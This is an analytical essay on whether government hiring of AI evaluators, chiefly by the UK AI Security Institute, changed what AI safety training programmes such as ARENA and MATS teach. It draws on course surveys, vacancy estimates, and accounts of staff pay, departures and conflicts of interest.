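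In the survey at the end of the course, participants rated their confidence in designing evaluations at 6.0 out of 7, higher than their confidence in the practical tasks for reinforcement learning (5.4) or for studying the inside of networks (5.6). They estimated that learning the evaluation material on their own with ARENA's exercises would have taken 1.6 weeks, compared with 3.2 weeks for reinforcement learning and 3.7 for studying the inside of networks.

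These results may mean that evaluation is easier for a good programmer to learn, in which case a shortage of basic evaluation skills should not last long. Or the week might have covered only the easy part, so participants felt confident because they had not yet seen how a test can mislead. The organisers leaned towards the second explanation, since they took the low estimate as a reason to add harder material.

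### The later cohorts

ARENA has kept the week in every course since. The table shows how participants rated their own knowledge of evaluation at the start and end of each course, and how long they thought they would have needed to learn the material alone.

| Course | Applications | Participants | Knowledge of evaluation, out of 10 | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | About 350 | 33 | No comparable figure | 1.6 |
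| April–May 2025 | 330–350 | 28 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 1.3 |
| September–October 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 1.5 |
| January–February 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 4.5 to 7.9 | About 1.6 |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 |

The estimate for early 2026 is the 9.4 weeks that participants gave for the whole course, minus the time for the other three topics.

In spring 2025 ARENA moved evaluation from before reinforcement learning to after it, which made little difference to how participants engaged with either topic. Their confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 4.2 to 9.0 out of 10, the largest gain the organisers reported in any topic. Participants are unlikely to have become near-experts in five days, so the increase probably reflects a real but narrower gain in their confidence that they could complete the kind of exercise they had just been taught.

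In autumn 2025 ARENA noted that people become more aware of what they do not know as they learn, so a self-rating from the first day is a poor baseline. The following winter, it asked participants how accurately they had rated themselves at the start. Roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. None of the surveys tested whether participants could design a sound evaluation.

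The UK institute became more visible at ARENA in 2025. After participants in the first evaluation cohort said the course had ended abruptly, the organisers introduced careers talks. Two of the three speakers that spring, Joseph Bloom and Shannon Yang, worked at the institute, and both returned in the autumn. Cozmin Ududec, also of the institute, spoke during the autumn's evaluation week, when participants learned to build agents in Inspect. By then ARENA had been teaching evaluation for a year, so these visits cannot be the reason it added the evaluation week, though they could have encouraged participants to apply to the institute.

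The institute's part in the careers talks then shrank. In early 2026 Yang gave one of the two talks, and that summer one speaker came from MATS and the other from Apollo Research. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn has spoken in every evaluation week since spring 2025, so Apollo has been represented there more consistently than the government.

For its summer 2026 course, ARENA added material on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Participants liked it, but they found the evaluation exercises less polished than those in earlier weeks and got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on how to tell a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. The blogger had struggled with similar questions in 2024, and the institute had included statistics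 in its list of skills that June.

Few participants chose evaluation as a favourite. Only one of 26 did in summer 2026, compared with nine for networks' internals and eight for reinforcement learning, and three of 28 did in spring 2025. Participants still seem to have found it useful. They finished the summer course more confident in evaluation than in either of the other two topics, and several who criticised the evaluation week wanted ARENA to keep it.

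ARENA received 571 applications for that course, over 50% more than for the previous one. The evaluation week probably did not cause the increase, since it had been part of the course for almost two years. ARENA scheduled a ninth course for October and November 2026.

### Programmes that changed less, and a new one

BlueDot Impact's alignment course covered evaluation by late 2024, but in much less depth. The blogger was taking its week on technical governance, which included evaluations and assigned *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. This Google DeepMind paper argues that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before and after releasing them. The blogger learned from it why evaluation matters, then used Inspect, the bounty's rules and OpenAI's guidance to learn how to do it. It is unclear when or why BlueDot added the topic. A reading list is easy to change, so including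 the topic there is weaker evidence of an organisation's priorities than adding a new week of exercises would be.

The number of evaluation projects at mentored fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs depends largely on what the supervisors study, so it can change without anyone redesigning a course. If two more supervisors become interested in evaluation, more fellows will work on it, and the organisers may never need to announce or explain the change. This makes a shift harder to date at a fellowship than at ARENA, and even harder to trace to government vacancies.

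Fellowships could also supply evaluators without teaching evaluation as a separate subject. Jay Bailey, a former Amazon software engineer, took part in a MATS cohort in 2023 and later became a founding member of the UK institute's staff, according to Arcadia Impact. He worked there as a research engineer for 20 months before Arcadia hired him to lead the technical work on Inspect Evals. Some ARENA graduates went on to MATS or LASR Labs, so a fellowship could gain people with evaluation skills and knowledge of Inspect without teaching either.

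The International Programme on AI Evaluations covered only evaluation. Its organisers designed a pilot for 2026, with online teaching from February to April and a week in Valencia in May. The online part would take students about 20 hours a week, or roughly 250 hours in total, compared with perhaps 40 hours for ARENA's evaluation week. Students would learn several methods, use tools including Inspect, and attend workshops on cyber-attacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Small teams would also carry out original studies that they might publish.

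The extra time lets the programme address a confusion that a short course might not cover. People use "evaluation" for both fixed benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks can compare many models with little effort but may miss unexpected behaviour, which red-teaming can find, although it is hard to repeat. The organisers wanted students to understand the limits of each method and how to combine them.

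The organisers gave two main reasons for founding the programme. They saw a need for an academic course devoted to evaluation, alongside the existing bootcamps, online courses and fellowships. They also thought that academic credentials would help evaluators inform the people making decisions about AI. They planned to expand the pilot into a full master's degree the following academic year. The intended students included graduates, technical researchers on AI safety teams, and people who might later hold decision-making positions. Some of these positions would presumably be in government, but the organisers did not cite government vacancies as a reason for the programme. The funder Open Philanthropy supported it.

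| Programme | What changed | When | Did organisers cite government vacancies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | A new week on evaluation | September 2024 | No; they cited the field's importance and the lack of teaching materials |
| BlueDot Impact | Evaluation was part of one week's reading | By December 2024 | No known explanation |
| Arcadia Impact's engineering taskforce | Paid work on Inspect Evals, alongside volunteers | January 2025 | No; the UK institute paid it to manage the collection |
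| International Programme on AI Evaluations | A new academic course | February–May 2026 | No; they cited a gap in academic training |

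## Whether government hiring caused the change in training

ARENA taught its first week on evaluation in September 2024, 15 months after Hogarth's public appeal for AI specialists. If government hiring caused that change and others like it, four things should be true. The hiring should have come first. Programme organisers should say that government jobs influenced them, or at least have some way of responding to those jobs. Enough graduates should have joined the institutes for organisers to notice. The programmes should have changed more than they would have if only AI companies and nonprofits had wanted evaluators.

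### Which came first

| Date | Event | Source of demand for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, which ARC Evals had tested beforehand | AI company and nonprofit |
| June 2023 | Hogarth appeals for specialists | UK government |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a policy that ties its safety measures to test results | AI company |
| November 2023 | The UK founds its institute | UK government |
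| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy offers grants for benchmarks that test AI agents | Charitable funder |
| Early 2024 | The UK institute advertises ten jobs | UK government |
| September 2024 | ARENA teaches its first evaluation week | |

Government recruitment came before ARENA's evaluation week, but so did everything else in the table. The order of events is therefore consistent with government hiring having caused the change, but does not favour it over the other sources of demand.

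The idea of evaluation as a job is also older than the institutes. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals (now METR), said in a talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, that it should be somebody's job to look at AI models and decide whether they were going to kill us. She said most other people in the area were working on automated benchmarks, while her team ran laborious tests to determine whether a particular model threatened humanity's survival. The UK institute later hired people for both kinds of work.

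In one case, a training programme helped to create the demand for evaluators. MATS alumni started Apollo Research, which was advising the UK taskforce by October 2023 and later employed ARENA graduates. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

### How programmes choose what to teach

ARENA's organisers cited the growth of evaluation jobs at AI companies as well as in governance, so government was at most part of their reasoning. MATS tracks employers' needs more formally. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts about the people they needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) reports the results.

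Most of these employers wanted what the report called "iterators", researchers who can quickly design an experiment, run it and choose the next one. Good evaluators need these skills, but so do good researchers in most other experimental work on AI. The report's summary ranked the needs of company safety teams, small and growing technical organisations, and independent researchers, with no separate entry for government. MATS was clearly willing to adjust to employers, but in early 2024 it was mostly looking at employers outside government.

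MATS does not set its research topics by counting vacancies either. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that a committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates everyone who applies to be a mentor. These ratings largely determine which topics MATS supports. Governance researchers' share of the programme had barely changed in two years, partly because the committee had tended to rate them lower. This suggests that MATS did not shift towards governance in response to government recruitment. However, the share is a poor measure of how much evaluation MATS fellows do, because most mentors who work on evaluation would count as technical.

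The UK institute could also influence MATS through mentors, whether or not it had vacancies. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS listed the institute among its mentors' employers, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and others. A mentor from the institute can give a fellow an evaluation to build. If several did so, MATS would produce more evaluators without having decided to.

### How many graduates the institutes hired

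Programmes publish many figures on their alumni's careers, but these seldom show how many work at a government institute. MATS said in its call for applications to its ninth programme that over 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo "and more". That total could include only a handful at the institute.

BlueDot Impact similarly claims that "hundreds" of its more than 7,000 graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK institute. The institute has only about 200 staff, so most of these graduates are probably at the two companies. Some may have worked there before they took a course, since the courses take only 25 to 40 hours. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but does not say how many people that is. It names the UK institute first in a list of six employers.

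The most useful evidence is a comment by Ryan Kidd, probably from late 2024 and collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at an AI safety institute and that "several" were already at the UK's. If "several" means three to eight people, they made up 6% to 16% of the roughly 50 technical staff the institute probably had by then, but at most about 3% of MATS alumni, who numbered at least 240. The fellowship could therefore have been an important source of staff for the institute even though few of its alumni worked there.

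Two of the alumni are Jay Bailey, the former Amazon engineer, and Joseph Bloom, who leads the institute's model transparency team and is featured on the MATS website.

Other surveys cover more people but do not report the institutes separately. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships. He estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He judged by eye what counted as AI safety and called the results directional.

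| Source | When | Who answered or was counted | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni of programmes up to summer 2023 | 46% | 49% working or interning on AI alignment or control; 29% researching independently |
| MATS | December 2024 | 18 fellows who had extended their research | Not given | 61% working full-time on AI safety; 6% at technical safety organisations |
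| MATS | July–September 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to respond | Not given | Most at AI safety organisations |
| ARENA | October 2024 | 33 participants | Not given | 4 had full-time AI safety jobs |
| ARENA | October 2025 | 27 participants | 100% | 4 had full-time AI safety jobs |
| ARENA | June 2026 | 26 participants | 100% | 6 had full-time AI safety jobs |
| Clay | Undated | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Not applicable | About 80% in AI safety |

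The early MATS survey is the most careful of these, but it came too soon to test the claim. Its respondents had finished by summer 2023, and the UK institute had only 23 technical researchers the following February. The 2025 survey is better timed, but its data are less reliable. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and some of the employer figures look wrong. For one cohort, the survey puts 100% at a frontier AI company and 94% at an AI safety organisation.

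Adding up the programmes' claims would also count some people several times. Clay found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and that seven had moved directly between MATS and ARENA. Someone who took a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then MATS before joining the institute could appear in all three organisations' publicity.

### Hired because of a programme, or hired anyway

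Graduates who work at the institute may not have needed the programme to get there. ARENA's most recent survey shows that in June 2026, six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA said all six had agreed to them before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, two of them as a result of being at ARENA and the shared London office where it takes place. ARENA counted only those two as placements it might have caused, and neither person had an offer yet.

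The earlier courses are harder to interpret. The four participants with jobs in October 2025 included people continuing work they already had, though ARENA also credited the course with one part-time role and at least two applications in progress. All these surveys took place on or near the last day, so they miss people whom the course helped to find a job months later.

MATS asked its alumni about its influence. In the 2024 survey, 54% of the 72 respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. In 2025, the most common answers were again better skills (32 people) and a stronger résumé (30), followed by professional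 connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21).

These answers probably exaggerate the programme's effect. Alumni cannot know what would have happened if they had not attended, and they may feel grateful. MATS also chooses people who are likely to succeed. Its research phase lasted ten weeks at the time, and yams and colleagues wrote that picking applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. Such applicants could often have passed the UK institute's coding test without MATS, although they might not have thought of applying.

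BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment gives a rough idea of how much a training programme could overstate its influence. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that the course offered places to 342 people. According to an automatically generated summary posted under *2022 AI alignment course*, the share working on AI safety later rose from 5% to 37%, an increase of about 109 people. But 85 participants who benefited were already interested in such careers, and the course only sped up their progress. If all 85 are part of the increase, the course drew about 24 new people into the field, less than a quarter of the apparent effect. The summary may have simplified BlueDot's reasoning, and the course was too early and too general to provide much evidence about evaluators.

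This distinction matters less, though, for the claim about what programmes teach, which depends on whether enough graduates joined the institute for organisers to notice. Organisers who see five graduates join may decide to teach more evaluation, even if all five would have got the jobs anyway.

### How many junior vacancies there were

No institute has published the number of beginners it hires, but a rough estimate is possible for the UK. It needs four assumptions:

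1. The technical team grew from 30 people in May 2024 to 100 in June 2026. The AI Security Institute gave the first figure as "over 30" and the AI Security Institute later gave the second as "over 100", so both are minimums. Seventy more people in 25 months is a net gain of about 34 a year.
2. Each year 20% of staff leave and the institute replaces them. With an average team of 65, that adds 13 hires, for a total of 47 a year.
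3. A quarter of these jobs suit someone with little professional experience. That makes about 12 junior vacancies a year.
4. MATS and ARENA together produce 167 graduates a year. MATS had 446 fellows in four years, an average of about 112, and ARENA had 55 participants in 2025.

On these assumptions, there was one junior vacancy for every 14 graduates of these two programmes, so the institute could have hired at most 7% of them into junior posts.

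| Scenario | Staff leaving each year | Hires a year | Junior share | Junior vacancies a year | As a share of 167 graduates | As a share of 295 graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40 | 10% | 4 | 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 20% | 47 | 25% | 12 | 7% | 4% |
| High | 30% | 53 | 50% | 27 | 16% | 9% |

The last column accounts for MATS's growth to about 120 fellows per cohort by 2026. Two such cohorts a year plus ARENA's 55 participants make 295.

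The estimate of junior vacancies depends most on the share of jobs that are junior, which is also the least certain assumption. Raising that share from 10% to 50%, while keeping the other middle assumptions, increases the estimate from 5 to 23 vacancies a year. Staff turnover has a much smaller effect. As many as half the staff might leave each year, since many appointments last only 24 months, and the institute would then need about 66 recruits a year and have 16 or 17 junior vacancies. The uncertain headcounts matter even less. Growth from 39 to 100 would imply a net gain of 29 people a year, and growth from 31 to 120 a gain of 43, compared with 34 in the middle estimate.

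Two of the simplifications could make the estimate too low. Some graduates, such as the ten experienced software engineers on ARENA's September 2024 course, are not beginners and could compete for senior posts. If graduates could fill any of the 47 vacancies, the ceiling would rise to 28% of the 167. The institute's public target in February 2024 also implied hiring 27 to 37 researchers by the end of that year, which may have led organisers to expect more vacancies than there were.

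Other simplifications make the estimate too high. The institute also hired from companies, universities and the rest of government, and some of its technical staff work on alignment or other research instead of evaluation. LASR and many other programmes also produced graduates. Including the much smaller US institute would add very little to the estimate.

Under the middle estimate, if ARENA's graduates got their proportional share of the 12 junior vacancies, about four a year would join the institute, or two from each course. It seems unlikely that two jobs per course would persuade organisers to write a week of new exercises unless they also expected the exercises to be useful elsewhere.

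### Other employers and funders

AI companies had their own reasons to hire evaluators. Anthropic's September 2023 policy committed the company to stronger safeguards once its models reached certain levels of ability, so it had to measure those abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals* pointed out that many such policies relied on tests, that a decision not to release a model could be very expensive, and that a company might fight the result in court. Apollo thought existing tests were not reliable enough for this, partly because small changes in a prompt could alter a model's score.

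Companies also seem to have valued evaluation skills. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, some of them from government bodies. It reported that AI companies often used their own engineers to fill jobs putting safety measures into products, which made it difficult for fellows to get hired. But the companies would consider outsiders for safety research if they had specific expertise, and MATS gave evaluating language models as an example. Someone who wanted to join Anthropic or OpenAI therefore had a good reason to learn evaluation.

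Some of these teams were growing faster than the UK institute. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. The institute's technical staff grew by about 80% a year between May 2024 and June 2026. Kidd did not give the size of the Anthropic team, but if it had 20 members, it would need 40 recruits to triple, more than the institute's net gain. However, alignment science is not all evaluation, and Kidd was speaking well after ARENA had added its week.

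Open Philanthropy may have influenced training more directly than any employer did. In November 2023 it offered grants for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents carry out realistic tasks, and it also paid for training programmes. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it funded ARENA's courses in 2025 and 2026. Funders told yams and colleagues that they wanted more proposals on a few existing research directions, and their report gave Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals as an example. An organiser who depended on such a funder would have noticed its interest in evaluation, and probably would not have needed to be asked to teach it. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked ARENA to do so.

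Programmes were also responding to a general call for more people. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews, reports that people in the field had been telling outsiders for at least a year that they were needed, while launching programmes to prepare for their arrival. Much of the growth in training, including some in evaluation, would probably have happened without the institutes.

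But some of this demand depended on government. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and publish frameworks for managing them. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he helped with the wording in his first few days at the UK institute, to get the technical details right. Companies need evaluators to keep such promises, so by helping to negotiate them, the UK may have created more evaluation jobs in companies than it advertised itself. If so, government would have had a large effect on training through these promises rather than through its own hiring.

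### Evaluation as a recognised career

The best argument that government hiring had a large effect is that it made evaluation a recognised career, regardless of the number of vacancies. Before 2023, someone who wanted to test AI models for dangerous abilities could work for a small nonprofit or for the companies that built the models. The UK institute offered the same work with a government salary, a public mission and famous colleagues, which gave an option to people who would never have joined an AI company. Students could now explain to their parents and supervisors what an evaluator was, and course organisers could assume that the job would still exist in a few years.

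Kidd's figure of 87% supports this argument, because although only a few alumni worked at the UK institute, nearly all the others were interested in working at an AI safety institute. Kidd took this as evidence that MATS was recruiting technical people who were happy to accept government pay. Experienced researchers were interested too. Irving wrote in October 2024 that people often asked why he had joined, in many cases because they were thinking of joining themselves. By 2026 he was recommending the institute to people early in their careers as one of the few places that combined a public mission, advanced research and excellent mentors.

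However, being interested in the institute did not commit MATS alumni to working there, and they could be interested in several employers at once. Kidd gave no figures for other employers. If 95% were interested in Anthropic, the 87% interested in the institute would look much less impressive. Few ARENA participants chose evaluation as their favourite topic, so they do not seem to have come to London mainly to become evaluators.

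The institute influenced which tools students use. In 2025 ARENA rewrote its exercises on AI agents to use the institute's Inspect framework, which it now considered "the industry standard for evaluations". But ARENA would probably have taught evaluation even without the institute, because METR, Apollo and the AI companies would still have needed evaluators.

### Senior recruits and an earlier trend

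The institute preferred experienced recruits in 2023 and 2024, which is one reason to doubt that its hiring had a large effect on training. A programme organiser who relied on its early adverts would have concluded that graduates needed several years of work experience.

The shortage of senior staff also limited how many juniors employers could take on. MATS found in interviews in late 2025 that organisations often had money and promising applicants but too few experienced people to supervise them, so they hired people who could work independently from the start and relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues. The interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work further within two to five years, because experienced engineers were much better at spotting bad code written by AI. Hiring managers also told Kidd that they had money and vacancies but found few applicants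 good enough.

The fellows' own experience also gave little encouragement. MATS followed up 18 fellows who had extended their research in 2024, when the UK institute was trying to double its team. They had more training than almost anyone else leaving an AI safety programme. By December, six were researching independently, four were doing PhDs, three had not found a job, one was at a technical safety organisation and one was learning new skills in industry. That leaves only three who could have joined the institute, and one of the 18 had co-founded a new organisation.

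UK AISI later became more open to beginners, saying in an advert for Bloom's team that it would consider "a range of experience levels". But this change came too late to explain why ARENA started teaching evaluation in 2024. By then, the trend that began with ARC Evals and the companies' policies was already well under way.

A few dozen mostly senior vacancies could not have drawn hundreds of beginners into evaluation, so direct hiring probably had a small effect on what programmes taught. The government could still have made evaluation look like a safer choice, and it certainly supplied a good tool for teaching it. The existing surveys cannot be used to measure how much the reassurance mattered, because no programme asked its applicants or organisers whether they would have chosen evaluation without a government employer. ARENA's stated reasons suggest that its organisers would have chosen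 it anyway.

### The US cuts as a test

If government hiring was sustaining the teaching of evaluation, a threat to that hiring should have reduced the teaching. In February 2025, reports of mass dismissals at NIST suggested that the US institute might lose most of its staff. ARENA still taught evaluation that spring and in every later course, and a new programme devoted entirely to evaluation began in 2026. At MATS, which has an office in Berkeley, the share of governance researchers stayed about the same over a period that probably included the cuts.

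This is some evidence against a strong dependence on American government jobs, but it is a weak test of the general claim. The threat lasted about two weeks, and NIST dismissed no technical staff in the end. ARENA is in London, where the UK institute was still hiring, and many of its participants could not have applied for an American government job anyway. ARENA had also already written its exercises, so keeping the week took much less work than creating it had. Dropping evaluation in 2025 would have strongly suggested that programmes depended on government demand, but they had several reasons to keep it, so the fact that they kept it is much weaker evidence that they did not.

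## Keeping evaluators, and what their recruitment cost other employers

The UK institute gave 24-month appointments to all 15 specialists on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list. If they started around the time the institute reported them, four appointments end in April and May 2027 and six more end that October. The institute can ask for extensions, and the specialists can compete for permanent jobs like anyone else, but each has a fixed date by which to decide whether to leave.

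The time limit is a condition of hiring without open competition. In Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025), a minister, Georgia Gould, explained that departments could hire this way "to meet an urgent business need". That describes the weeks before the 2023 summit well, but it is a poor description of testing every new generation of AI models, which has no obvious end.

### Pay and the "tour of duty"

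The AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, or about $195,000. Even promotion to the top would not raise that much, since the institute advertised its director's job in 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500. The pay gap with AI companies has widened because they pay partly in shares. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion.

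Even nonprofits now offer higher pay than the government. METR, one of the taskforce's first partners, was offering salaries of up to $503,000 by August 2026, more than two and a half times the institute's maximum. Its founder, Beth Barnes, still could not find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview.

Some staff saw the job as a "tour of duty" from the start, so not every departure is a failure. But the institute needs people to stay long enough to justify the effort of recruiting and vetting them, and to overlap with their successors. Someone who inherits a set of hacking puzzles, for example, has to know which ones gave misleading results and why.

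Reorganisation gave staff another reason to wonder about their future. When the government broke up DSIT in July 2026, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that an organisation like DSIT's successor would take 12 months to get going, during which about three generations of frontier models would come out. Computer Weekly reported that he wanted assurances that the institute would keep its momentum.

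The institute has published no figures on turnover or how long people stay. The closest official figure, from an undated answer on Parallel Parliament, is 148 departures from DSIT since its records began. That covers the whole department, and the evaluators were a tiny part of it.

### Where some of them went

Without a turnover rate, the only evidence is what happened to particular people. Tom Reed, who mostly tested models before their release, moved to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. Jay Bailey moved to Arcadia Impact to work on the institute's own collection of evaluations, so the government still got some of the benefit of his work.

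Jade Leung stayed at the institute, and in September 2026, almost three years after she arrived from OpenAI, she became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The leadership as a whole has changed more. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute still listed three of six prominent early leaders, Hogarth, Leung and Summerfield, but not Ilott, Irving or Gal. Gal may still work there in a less senior role. The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to the prime minister, and a new research director, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind.

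These cases don't show how often evaluators left, because people who found organisations or host podcasts are easier to trace than an engineer who quietly joins a bank. Moves to AI companies are especially hard to count. Matt Clifford, the clearest example, went to Anthropic, but he had been an adviser to the taskforce, never one of its evaluators.

### Irving's departure

Geoffrey Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving the institute for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places he could do his work. The institute had announced a San Francisco office in 2024, and a working one might have let him move without resigning.

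In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job to date, and he did not complain about pay or bureaucracy. When he joined, he found it slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind, though it became more bureaucratic as it grew. He wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways eased, because the institute had earned more freedom through good results. He stayed on as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to apply for his old job.

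The institute may have found him hard to replace because his work had changed. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, he spent 80% of that time advising most of the institute's research teams and the rest on alignment. He also told 80,000 Hours that the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, and that the juniors sometimes needed advice from someone more experienced. Losing one senior adviser can therefore slow several teams.

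More of the institute's staff went to Irving's next organisation, Resolution. The nonprofit, which launched as Sequent and is based mainly in Berkeley, studies how to align AI systems more capable than people. Two of its other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and others from that team joined them. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research nonprofit.

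Resolution could offer pay and funding that the civil service could not. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though without the shares that AI companies offer. The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is nearly twice the institute's £66 million annual budget, and Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

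Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders acknowledged that this might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and that they did not plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentorship. So it will compete with the institute for senior staff while leaving the institute and others to train junior researchers. However, the people who left the institute were mostly alignment researchers, and they are still working on AI safety.

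### What the institute took from others

The institute had built its own team by taking staff from other employers. TIME wrote in 2025 that the institute had "poached" big-name researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it had also hired from small nonprofits.

Departures hurt small organisations most. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, so two departures would remove nearly 6% of its team. Barnes said METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people.

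An employer that loses a safety researcher to the government may soon fill the post. A company can hire a replacement by outbidding a nonprofit, which may then recruit from a university. The organisation least able to compete is left with the vacancy, even though it may never have lost anyone to the government. This makes the harm hard to measure, and nobody has published an estimate.

Universities probably lost less than other employers, at least at first, because part-time recruits such as Gal and Summerfield kept their academic posts.

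### An example with ten hires

Suppose the institute hires ten people. Seven already work on AI safety: four on safety teams at AI companies, two at nonprofits and one in a university group. The other three are a software engineer from a bank, a microbiologist and a new graduate. The hires add only three people to the AI safety workforce at first, though later events can change that number a great deal.

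| What happens afterwards | Increase in people working on AI safety |
|---|---|
| The old employers leave all seven posts empty | 3 |
| They fill the posts by hiring from other safety teams | 3 |
| They fill five of the posts with people new to the field | 8 |
| They leave the posts empty, and one of the three newcomers would have entered the field anyway | 2 |
| They leave the posts empty, and two of the ten later quit AI safety | 1 |

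The institute has not published enough about its recruits' previous jobs to replace these invented numbers with real ones. In 2023 it probably took far more people from other employers than it brought into the field, because Hogarth wanted people with years of experience in frontier AI. It has since hired more people like Xander Davies, the young head of its red team. In a few years other employers may want to hire them as experienced evaluators, which would partly make up for the staff those employers lost to the institute.

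The institute's tools can also help other employers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that British testing firms could gain an advantage from a pool of workers all trained on Inspect, the institute's software. This would add to the supply of trained workers, but the gain would come from publishing the software, which the institute could have done with a smaller staff.

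### More influence in government

Moving people can also be worthwhile if they achieve more in the new job. Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for government. He said the companies already have a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government body or a nonprofit. He thought a company would probably take on some of a departing researcher's work, even though the researcher may feel that nobody else would pursue it. He also said it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

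He also said the institute's staff could do things that company researchers could not. They worked closely with policymakers and with national security officials, who know things about threats that outsiders do not. They could also get other governments to listen. When the institute presented its own research together with work by METR or Apollo Research, foreign officials took more notice than if the nonprofits had approached them alone. A nonprofit that lost an evaluator to the institute might therefore have gained an audience for its findings.

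The argument is strongest for large company teams. It is much weaker for a 35-person nonprofit that cannot fill its vacancies. Irving did not claim otherwise, since he recommended nonprofits as well as governments. The argument also holds only if the company replaces the lost work. If a safety team loses its only specialist in a subject and the company spends the salary on making models more capable, the company loses safety work that greater influence in the UK government does not directly replace.

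### Grants to outside researchers

The AI Security Institute also pays for research elsewhere and lists more than £15 million in grants. Resolution's founders put the Alignment Project, which the institute's alignment team ran, at £30 million, a figure that probably includes money from partners. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £15 million pays for 150 years of work, or about 18 months from a team as large as the institute's technical staff.

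That is a lot of money going back to universities and nonprofits, but it only partly makes up for losing evaluators. Much of it seems to go to alignment research. An organisation like METR, which has money but too few candidates, would gain little from a grant. Grants enlarge the field when they draw in somebody new, such as a mathematician who would otherwise have worked on something else, but not when they pay an established safety researcher to change projects.

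Giving out grants also takes staff time, because someone has to judge the proposals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, partly to avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they considered its most critical asset. Several members of the team that ran its largest grant programme left, which gives some support to their advice.

### Testing a former or future employer

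An evaluator who comes from an AI company may have to test a model that old friends built, or one whose success would raise the value of shares the evaluator owns. They may also hope to work for the company next.

Ian Hogarth had the best-known conflict of interest of this kind. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and he sold his stake after joining the taskforce that would test its models. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. If he sold at around the early 2023 valuation and Anthropic reaches $900 billion, the stake would be worth about 225 times what he sold it for, before accounting for dilution from new shares issued since.

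The sale ended Hogarth's financial interest in Anthropic's success, but not his old friendships or whatever good opinion of the company had led him to invest. It also set a precedent that was expensive for other recruits to follow. Hogarth could afford to work unpaid, but a young engineer whose savings are mostly in company shares might stay at the company instead.

The Frontier AI Taskforce promised in September 2023 to apply DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy to its staff and the standard business appointment rules to those who left. Those rules allow the government to delay a departing official's move to an outside employer or restrict their work there. A typical restriction is a temporary ban on lobbying, which has little effect on an engineer hired to write code. The engineer would still know which weaknesses the government tests for and which its tests tend to miss.

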